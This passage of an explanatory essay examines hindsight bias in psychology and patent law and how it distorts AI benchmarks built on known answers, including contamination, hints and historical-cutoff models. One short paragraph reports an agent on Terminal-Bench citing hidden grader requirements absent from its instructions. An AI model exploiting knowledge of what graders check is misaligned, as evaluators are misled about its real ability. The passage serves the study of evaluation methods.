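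One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating what had happened, but Fischhoff gave each group a different outcome, so most of them read something false. He used four events, two of them twice, with four outcomes each, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The probability rose by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled, which is like going from a probability of 20% to 33%.

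The outcome students read also changed which facts seemed important to them. Those who read that the British had won thought the officers' late caution was very relevant, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly mattered.

Some of the rise could have been reasonable. If the Gurkhas had won two of four similar wars, news of another victory should raise the estimate from two in four to three in five. Similarly, the fact that somebody has solved a problem is good evidence that it was solvable. But Fischhoff then told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the estimates of other students who did not know what had happened. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

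Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people immediately fit an outcome together with everything else they know about the event, without noticing. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might get lost.

Hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had only learned facts about other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved. If the bias works this way, experts can't easily avoid it, because the knowledge that helps them judge a field well also makes its past results look obvious.

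### The size of the bias and the effect of warnings

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and reported a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are the same size. Both analyses found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, which are a poor model of research.

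Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although its pooled estimate was slightly positive at 0.12.

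An effect of this size would not seriously distort most estimates of difficulty. If an attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success and hindsight doubles the odds, people will think success takes about 100 attempts instead of 200. But Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more people raised their estimate of its odds after learning that it had happened. People gave the least likely outcome in his study an average probability of about 6%, and many research successes are much less likely than that.

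Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Fischhoff concludes in his own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that warnings have "no discernible effect", and Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller bias in studies that tried to reduce it. Giving people a specific task looks more promising. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralised the bias by asking people to consider other possible outcomes. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen and colleagues asked people for a hindsight estimate and then a foresight one. The average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, enough to cancel the usual bias. Perhaps people adjust better when they have to give both estimates and can see that the questions differ.

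### Predicting what other people know

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether money would cure the problem. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. Camerer and colleagues described the guesses with a simple formula:

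guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the first group's average prediction.

Someone who ignores the actual earnings has w = 0, and someone who assumes everybody knew them has w = 1. The students earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right figure, so they had a reason to ignore what they knew, but their guesses were still biased towards the actual earnings. Telling them the right figure after each guess didn't reduce the bias. When students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, the bias fell by about half, apparently in part because the less biased traders were slightly more active.

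The company Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. Camerer and colleagues suggest that a student who knew the 1980 figure might expect any reader to add the 30 cents back. But the sentence about the acquisition stands out from the rest of the report only to a reader who already knows that earnings rose, because it explains the rise.

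A 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a much larger error. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* reports that the tappers expected listeners to name half the songs. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5%, so the tappers overestimated the success rate by a factor of 20. If we assume that each song seemed 100% obvious to its tapper, Camerer and colleagues' formula gives w = (50 − 2.5) ÷ (100 − 2.5), or about 0.49. A person can therefore give considerable weight to other people's ignorance and still overestimate their success rate by a factor of 20, because the true rate is so low.

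### Patents and the question of what was obvious

Patent offices and courts have to judge the difficulty of discoveries after the fact. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) explains that the test is now whether the invention was obvious on the day the inventor applied for the patent, although a court may not consider the question until long afterwards.

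Mandel, a law professor, gave mock jurors scenarios based on litigated patents. Each scenario described the field, some earlier inventions and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. One group also read a final sentence revealing the invention. In a scenario about a product for teaching baseball, 71% of jurors who read this sentence thought the solution was obvious, compared with 34% of those who didn't. For a fishing lure, the figures were 54% and 23%. According to 271 Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), jurors who called an invention obvious were more confident in that judgment if they had been told what it was.

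These results don't show how obvious the inventions were. Jurors who had not seen the invention may have called it non-obvious because they couldn't think of a solution, when an experienced designer of fishing lures would have thought of one quickly. To find out, someone would have to give the problem to such designers and count how many came up with the invention.

American courts have tried several ways of controlling hindsight. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges that before deciding whether an invention was obvious, they must establish what already existed, how the invention differed from it, and the level of skill in the field. Courts may also consider indirect evidence, such as other people's failure to solve the same problem. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most patent cases, added a stricter test, under which a court could call a combination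 of known parts obvious only if it found some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them.

Mandel tested these methods and found that neither the Graham steps nor the suggestion test significantly reduced the bias. Explicit warnings to the jury did not help either, and Mandel (2006) reports in *Patently Non-Obvious* that the indirect evidence did not cure the problem. Some evidence suggests that timing matters, at least in other kinds of case. In *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, Conklin (2022) tried giving jurors a prompt before they heard the evidence, and according to JD Supra it reduced hindsight bias significantly.

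Correcting for hindsight can also go too far. In *Not So Obvious After All*, Lunney and Johnson (2012) report that obviousness was the reason for less than 5% of patent holders' losses in 2005, and conclude that "almost nothing was obvious" to the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of the suggestion test in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). In *Cycles of Obviousness*, Holte and Sichelman (2019) found that courts declared substantially more inventions obvious afterwards. Without an independent measure of how hard the inventions were to find, we can't tell whether the courts' decisions became more accurate.

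In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting the decision so that people judge whether a solution was obvious before they learn what it was. This puts them in the position of the jurors who did not read the final sentence. 271 Blog describes the method as imperfect but far more accurate than existing methods. But somebody still has to describe the problem without giving away the solution, and that person will usually know the solution.

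### How hindsight enters a test question

Anyone who writes a question about a past discovery has the same difficulty. Suppose someone wants to test whether an AI model could have discovered Kepler's laws from what astronomers knew at the time. They have to decide what to tell the model, and they already know which information turned out to matter.

A question that leaves out irrelevant facts can give away much of the answer. Suppose 30 facts are available and three are needed. There are 4,060 ways to choose three facts from 30, so including only the three needed facts in the question provides about 12 bits of information. By Levin's formula, this could make a blind search up to about 4,000 times faster. The person who wrote the question may not notice, because people who know an outcome tend to think they would have recognised the relevant facts without knowing it, as Fischhoff's students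 did.

A question's wording may also reveal which assumption is wrong. "What shape is the orbit of Mars, if it is not a circle?" is much easier than "How does Mars move?", which leaves the solver to work out that the orbit might not be a circle. A question that mentioned genes switching an enzyme off would have removed the main obstacle for Dunbar's students. Some tests that ask AI models to rediscover relativity give this kind of help in their prompts.

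Finally, the wording of a question can reveal the form of the answer. If a question asks what power of a planet's distance from the Sun gives its period, the solver already knows that the law is a power law and has only to find the exponent. Jupiter's distance of 5.2 astronomical units and period of 11.9 years are enough to find it, because log 11.9 ÷ log 5.2 is about 1.5. Multiple-choice questions reveal even more, since they include the correct answer.

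Hindsight can also affect the marking. If a model writes that the orbit is "somewhat flattened", a marker who knows it is an ellipse may give the model credit for finding that.

### What a test designer can do

In the equivalent of Mandel's proposal, someone who doesn't know the answer writes the question. One person chooses a result and a date, and a second person, who knows the field but not the result, writes questions using only what was in print by that date. This is hardly possible for famous discoveries, because every physicist knows how relativity turned out, but it could work for recent or obscure ones. Many of the questions will not lead to the chosen result. If the first person keeps only the one in five that do, this selection reintroduces some hindsight, but at most about 2.3 bits, since 2^2.3 is about 5.

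The other remedies have costs of their own:

| What the designer can do | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Supply everything from a fixed source, such as ten years of a journal, instead of selected facts | The test takes longer to run, and the choice of journal is still a hint |
| Add irrelevant facts and plausible but wrong assumptions | The designer has to invent convincing ones, and a solver may fail because of the extra reading |
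| Include some problems that have no solution | The designer needs more problems, and usually has to invent them to be sure that no solution exists |
| Write the marking rules in advance and give them to markers who did not write the question | Strict rules may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Try the question on experts who do not know the answer | It uses a lot of expert time, and if all of them fail, the designer learns only that the question is hard |
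| Write the question before anyone has found the answer | The answer may take years to arrive, or never come |

A test designer who has to leave some hints in can still measure each hint's effect by running the test with and without it, as experimenters did with the radiation problem. If a model fails all 100 runs without the hint, its chance of success is probably below about 3%. Finding out whether that chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000 would take many more runs.

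## AI benchmarks built on known results

Benchmark designers who use known results do part of the research before the test begins. Somebody has already solved the problem, so the designers only have to state it clearly and record the answer. How much work this leaves for the AI system depends on the type of test. In an examination, a model answers self-contained questions. In a reproduction test, an agent tries to obtain the result of finished research from a description of it. In a rediscovery test, an agent gets a research question and some data, and tries to reach the published conclusion without seeing the paper.

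| Part of research | Examination | Reproduction of a paper | Rediscovery from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Framing it | Supplied | Supplied | Mostly supplied, but the agent decides exactly what to measure |
| Searching for an answer | Left to the model, which knows that an answer exists and what form it takes | Mostly supplied, but the agent fills in details that the paper omits | Left to the agent, using data known to contain a result |
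| Knowing when to stop or change course | Easier than in research, because the problem has a solution | Easier, because the method has already worked | Easier, because there is something to find |
| Verification | The examiner compares the answer with the recorded one | The agent can compare its result with the published one | Left to the agent, but the marker looks for the published conclusion |
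| Writing it up | A number or formula | Working code | A short conclusion |

For *Riemann-Bench* (2026), mathematicians contributed 25 problems from their own research that had routinely taken them weeks to solve. Each problem has a single answer, which is a formula or number. This format reveals from the start that a neat answer exists, which the mathematician who first worked on the problem may not have known.

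*First Proof* (2026) explains that questions in the benchmarks FrontierMath and RealMath have a number or formula as the answer so that a program can mark them. The model therefore doesn't have to prove anything. It can work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and give the right formula, whereas a mathematician working on an open question would still have to prove that the pattern continues.

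### Research-level mathematics questions

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them private. The hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the news site QbitAI (2026). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6% for the model of that name. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. A score of 97.6% therefore corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

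*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collection of 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, who wrote most of them at a three-day workshop in May 2026. Each question had to have a unique answer that nobody could realistically guess. Many of the mathematicians would have preferred to ask about their current research, but solutions could use only publicly accessible work, which excluded questions that depended on unpublished results.

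The organisers gave each question to five models and accepted it only if at most three answered correctly. In these first attempts, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions. In September, newer models had one attempt each, and the best two solved 91. Only one question has gone unsolved across all rounds. Stump and colleagues conclude that this style of question "has reached its limits" for the best models, although it is still informative about weaker ones.

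The rise from 44 to 91 probably exaggerates four months of progress. The first scores came from the same attempts used to select the questions, and a question was slightly more likely to be accepted if a model happened to fail it. This may be part of why GPT-5.5 did better later in May, when it tried every question 20 times and was right in 52% of its attempts. The September models could also search the web and run code. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 90 questions with code execution and 68 without it.

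An answer key also shows which of a model's repeated attempts are correct. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in only 15% of its attempts, but it solved 44 questions at least once. Weaker models with 20 tries each had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September. With the key, an examiner can count one correct answer in 20 as a success, but a researcher who gets 20 different answers to an open question still has to work out which of them, if any, is right.

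Answer keys can be wrong too. Stump and colleagues corrected four of their answers during the later rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. They also report that Epoch revised 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026 and removed 12 more, so 42% had contained errors. The Tier 4 scores of 38% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. The progress is still real, because recent models also score differently on the corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before Astra, scored 83.0% on it.

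### Contamination by exact copies

A high score is poor evidence of problem-solving if the model has seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to detect this in base models, which are language models that have not yet had the training that rewards useful answers. The researchers showed a base model some solved examples and a new test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the input.

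The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with the official solutions, and in one problem it copied the misspelling "examble". It also reproduced 35% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers then recalculated the scores of four base models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. However, the method misses any answers that a model learned but didn't write out.

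Agents can also learn what a benchmark's marker will check, which gives them a hint that no researcher gets. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with hidden tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden requirements that were not in its instructions. An earlier model, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

Keeping questions private is a partial defence. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private questions in the original Tier 4. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this, they should have done better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them, compared with 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the questions OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign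 of an advantage, but a moderate one could go undetected in groups this small.

### Contamination by close relatives

A model can also benefit from training on a question that looks different from a test question but has essentially the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder test drawn from the competition site CodeForces. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text, but the best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the equivalent questions the researchers had found.

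Researchers measured the effect with MuSR, a test with questions about short stories such as murder mysteries. They split the test in half, rewrote each of the 125 questions in one half four times, and put the 500 new versions into a training set of 10,000 examples. Models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than models trained without the rewritten questions. The models had therefore learned how to solve this type of question, as well as the particular ones they had seen.

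The gain may have been narrow, like the one Sweller and Cooper's algebra students made from worked examples. The models' scores mostly stayed flat on a related test that also used detective stories. This is only weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test anyway. In programming, by contrast, training on problems similar to those in MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

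The size of the effect on real benchmarks is uncertain. Spiesberger and colleagues based the four copies per question on how often relatives of MBPP problems occur in Olmo's data, but they found no relatives of MuSR questions there. Because they copied all 125 questions at once, one training example in 20 came from the test. They also used small models. They warn against treating the study as "debunking" what language models can do, since it suggests that part of the improvement on benchmarks is shallow, not that the improvement is an illusion.

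Using knowledge of similar problems is also a normal part of research, as when a mathematician draws on a related proof. But benchmark questions come from well-studied areas, where similar problems are common, while a researcher's problem may not resemble any known one. In that case, the benchmark score overstates how well an AI would do on the researcher's problem.

Rebuilding a test from recent material is one way to check whether a model's score was inflated by its training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have been in its models' training data, so it made a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder to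 exploit.

### Hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was an early experiment that directly measured how much hints help agents with research. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than three in a series of 21 records.

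Each of the 19 tasks began with the program behind one record, and the agent had to make it faster. Zhao and colleagues compared its improvement with the one that the next human record-holder had made:

share of speed-up recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − next human record).

If the old record was ten minutes, the next was eight and the agent managed nine, it recovered 50%.

The agents worked either without hints or with descriptions of what the next record-holder had changed. The descriptions came in three formats: pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a plain text summary, and a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The best model, o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode, and 46% with all three descriptions and the most elaborate search procedure.

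So the hints at least doubled what o3-mini achieved, but it still missed more than half of the speed-up after being told what to change. With only the short paper, it recovered between 12% and 25%, much less than with the pseudocode. Like the British laboratories that tried to build a laser from articles, the agents needed details that a paper tends to leave out. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one description than with none, probably because it introduced errors while attempting complicated changes. A hint that replaces the search for an idea is of little use to an agent that can't carry the idea out. GPT-5.5 was able to do this with Hasan and colleagues' proof sketches.

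The standard tasks were also separate, so an agent's mistakes in one did not carry over to the next. When o3-mini was given all the hints but had to build on its own earlier programs, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. Researchers normally have to build on their own work, including its mistakes, so separate tasks make a long project look easier than it is.

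The comparison with and without hints is an imperfect measure of discovery. Without hints, an agent got credit for any speed-up, whether or not the contestants had found it. Some of the records may also have been in the models' training data, although the low scores suggest the models had not memorized them well. Zhao and colleagues say their benchmark mainly tests reproduction rather than innovation.

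All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Newer agents have worked on the speedrun without hints, but measuring how much a hint helps also requires runs with one.

### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more of the research to do. It turns the main finding of each of 30 recent papers about the behaviour of language models into a task. The agent receives a research question, the datasets and the measure to use, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. It has to plan an experiment, run it and report what it finds.

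In one task, an agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. The agent learns from the question that position might matter, which the original researchers had to think of themselves. It then mainly has to move the information around and measure the accuracy. The best agent scored 91.7 out of 100 on this task, the highest score on any of the examples that Wang and colleagues give. The original paper is also well known, so the agent may have remembered the answer.

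A language model marks each report by splitting it into separate claims and comparing them with the paper's. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent can't do well just by making many claims or only one safe one. In runs mainly from August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average, 46.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Results varied a lot between repeated runs on the same task.

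Most errors came from planning the experiment or drawing conclusions from it, and relatively few from writing the code. In one study, the original researchers tested a model for racial bias by removing every sign of race from patients' medical notes, adding back a single label and comparing the model's predictions. The agents added labels without first removing the other signs of race, so they could not tell what effect the labels had. The children in Klahr and Nigam's study made the same kind of mistake when they changed the ball and the slope together. Two of the four agents scored zero on the racial bias task in every run.

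Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing scores on papers of the same difficulty level from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Models did not consistently score higher on older papers. GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older papers of medium difficulty and 23.1 on newer ones, but on hard papers it scored 22.6 on older ones and 31.0 on newer ones. Each group contained only one to eight papers, so the check could have missed all but a large effect, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have ruled contamination out. The agents could also have searched for the original papers online, but there was no sign of this in the logs.

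A test based on rediscovery may also penalise an agent for finding something true that the paper doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues checked the claims marked as wrong and found that between 4.5% and 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives. Most of the others contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question.

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by giving little weight to the published answer. It has 40 tasks based on studies from ten sciences, including astronomy and neuroscience. The agent receives data and a neutral goal, and decides what to claim. Up to 80 of the 100 points depend on the quality of its two best claims, including whether the evidence supports them and whether the agent tested other explanations. Matching the original study's findings earns at most 10 points.

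The four agents all ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it is unsurprising that their scores ranged only from 58.4 to 60.3. They earned about 79% of the points for showing how their claims followed from the data, but only 11% to 16% of the points for controls and 9% to 14% for checking that a result survived reasonable changes to the analysis. Together with the failures on FIRE-Bench, this suggests that agents were much better at running an analysis than at testing whether its result was wrong. The same may not be true of the best current models, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mid-range model and ran with extended reasoning switched off.

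Another language model graded the agents, and the benchmark's designers have not yet compared its grades with those of human experts. They can show that the agents had no access to the original conclusions during the test, but not that DeepSeek's model had never seen the papers in training. They also say that a high score would not amount to a real discovery, which would need new data and confirmation by independent teams. Before accepting a study, they confirmed that its main results could be recovered from the data, so every agent worked with a dataset known to contain a finding.

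### The case for known-answer benchmarks

Known-answer benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues put the total model cost on FIRE-Bench at $2.21 to $12.67 per agent. A benchmark of open problems can cost far more and distinguish less well between models. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, budgeting $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra's run cost roughly $20,000. The other four models all scored zero, although two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved 90 and 79 of the Leipzig questions.

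Even a benchmark that models have nearly solved can be informative. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, argued that people can use a high score to predict how a model will do on similar tasks. A model that does well on GPQA should be able to answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions. Burnham thinks people are wrong to expect the score to predict something broader, such as the automation of scientific work. His colleague Tom Adamczewski admitted making this mistake. In 2020, he would have expected AI to have much larger effects on the economy by the time it could answer half of the GPQA questions.

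In mathematics, rising benchmark scores did come before discoveries. The record on FrontierMath Tier 4 had risen from about 5% to 38% by March 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem posed by Erdős. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5, which scores 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4. The rising scores were a useful warning even though the benchmark's answers were already known, but they did not indicate which open problems would be solved, or how soon.

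Scores on these benchmarks also don't translate directly to open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems on Tier 4 but only 2 of the 68 Erdős problems within the budget. Known answers are only one reason for the gap. Thomas Bloom chose the Erdős problems for being difficult and interesting, and most had resisted decades of work by mathematicians. Astra also had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it could have failed even after finding a correct argument. Isolating the effect of known answers would require two equally difficult sets of problems, one solved and one unsolved, but it is hard to judge the difficulty of an unsolved problem.

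Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their own benchmark also leaves out part of research. It tests whether a model can solve problems but not whether it can pose them, and Erdős was as famous for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved.

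## Tests that remove the answer from the model's knowledge

Researchers can't test whether a model could have discovered relativity if it has already read about the theory. Some avoid this problem by training a model only on text written before a discovery. Others use a modern model but disguise the discovery or invent a world whose laws nobody has written about.

### The Einstein Test

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed the Einstein Test in 2026. The developers of an AI system first give its design and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system may learn only from this collection and from any simulations of the physical world that the committee provides.

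The testers next tell the system which problem to work on, but they must not guide it, for example by drawing attention to a fact that only hindsight shows to be important. While the system works, a team of experts acts as its research assistant and supplies any experimental data it asks for, provided that scientists of the period could have obtained the data. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical one or better.

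Even the people who proposed the rule against guiding the system find it difficult to follow. They suggest testing whether a system can discover special relativity by asking it to explain the behaviour of light, or time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks). But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, when Einstein published the theory that predicted it, so asking about it gives away part of the answer.

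Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it found general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The cutoff year determines which discoveries the model has to make itself. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read it. That model would still have to find the right mathematics and the field equations, which took Einstein most of the next eight years. A 1906 cutoff would also test whether a model could come up with the equivalence idea.

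A system could fail a test like this and still be good at research. Thousands of physicists had the same information as Einstein and did not find general relativity. A test using many smaller discoveries would be more informative, because testers could estimate the system's success rate and compare it with that of ordinary scientists. The proposers do not say how many breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce.

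### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hla described physical observations to it and asked for explanations, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

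One prompt described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets of energy. For general relativity, Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, who cannot tell whether the lift is accelerating or standing still in a gravitational field. According to 张, the model failed most of the time and usually imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

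Even the partial successes are hard to interpret. Einstein's thought experiment about a lift was one of the most important ideas behind general relativity, and Hla acknowledged that the prompts made the task easier than his. Hla also taught the model to follow instructions using answers written by modern language models. Those answers may have introduced later ideas, even if they never mentioned a later discovery.

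Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that later knowledge can leak into such a collection through modern documents with the wrong date and old books with a modern introduction or footnotes. The team used software to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but the finished model still contained some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

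A third model has a cutoff of 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library collections. To avoid the problem with Hla's instruction training, they took all the example answers from documents written before the cutoff.

They then tested several historical models with questions about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. One version of the 1913 model showed some real knowledge of 0.6% of the events after its cutoff. The figure for Talkie was 0.9%. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that had started before 1913. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes got past the filter.

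These low figures may understate the leakage, because the models also missed many events from before their cutoffs. By the same standard, the 1913 model recalled 20.3% of the earlier events and Talkie 53.3%. If the 1913 model recalls leaked events at the same rate as legitimate ones, its training text may cover about 3% of later events (0.6 ÷ 20.3). The true share could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall something that appeared only once or twice in its training text. In a test of one discovery, a single misdated textbook could give away the answer.

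### Why a historical model's failure proves little

Luo and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| The 1913 model | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
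| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model this weak would almost certainly fail to discover quantum mechanics, whether or not language models in general can.

Some of the difference comes from modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of about 1800, the 1913 model's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Qwen3-4B was still well ahead, even though it has only about half as many parameters.

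The main problem is that too little old text survives. The surviving text is also full of errors, because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary scans performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

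Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. They expect this to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far behind current models. The collections so far are almost entirely in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German, so a model trained on these collections also lacks much of the relevant physics.

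Success would be stronger evidence than failure, as long as the testers could rule out a leak. Talkie has had one very small success of this kind. Levine and colleagues showed it example programs in Python, a language that did not exist in 1930, and asked it to write new ones. One example moved every letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the program that reverses this by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example, but larger models of this type are slowly getting better at the task. A series of tasks that starts this easy and gradually approaches real discoveries would be more informative than starting with relativity, because it would show how far each model gets.

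### Disguising the discovery

Current models are much more capable, but they have read about all the famous discoveries. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries to get around this by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, so that a model has to work out the solution from the description instead of recalling it by name.

A model may recognise a discovery despite its disguise, or it may fail because the new wording leaves out something it needed to understand the problem. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) probably had both problems.

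The experiment used five scientific disputes, three from history and two that the researchers made up. In each trial, a model with about 20 billion parameters saw two rival explanations and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, meaning it made the same predictions with less structure. One historical pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, an undetectable substance that was supposed to carry light. The researchers presented each dispute first in its original terms, then with every name replaced, and finally with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The model had 12 attempts at each version, and guessing would be right half the time.

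| Dispute | Original names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
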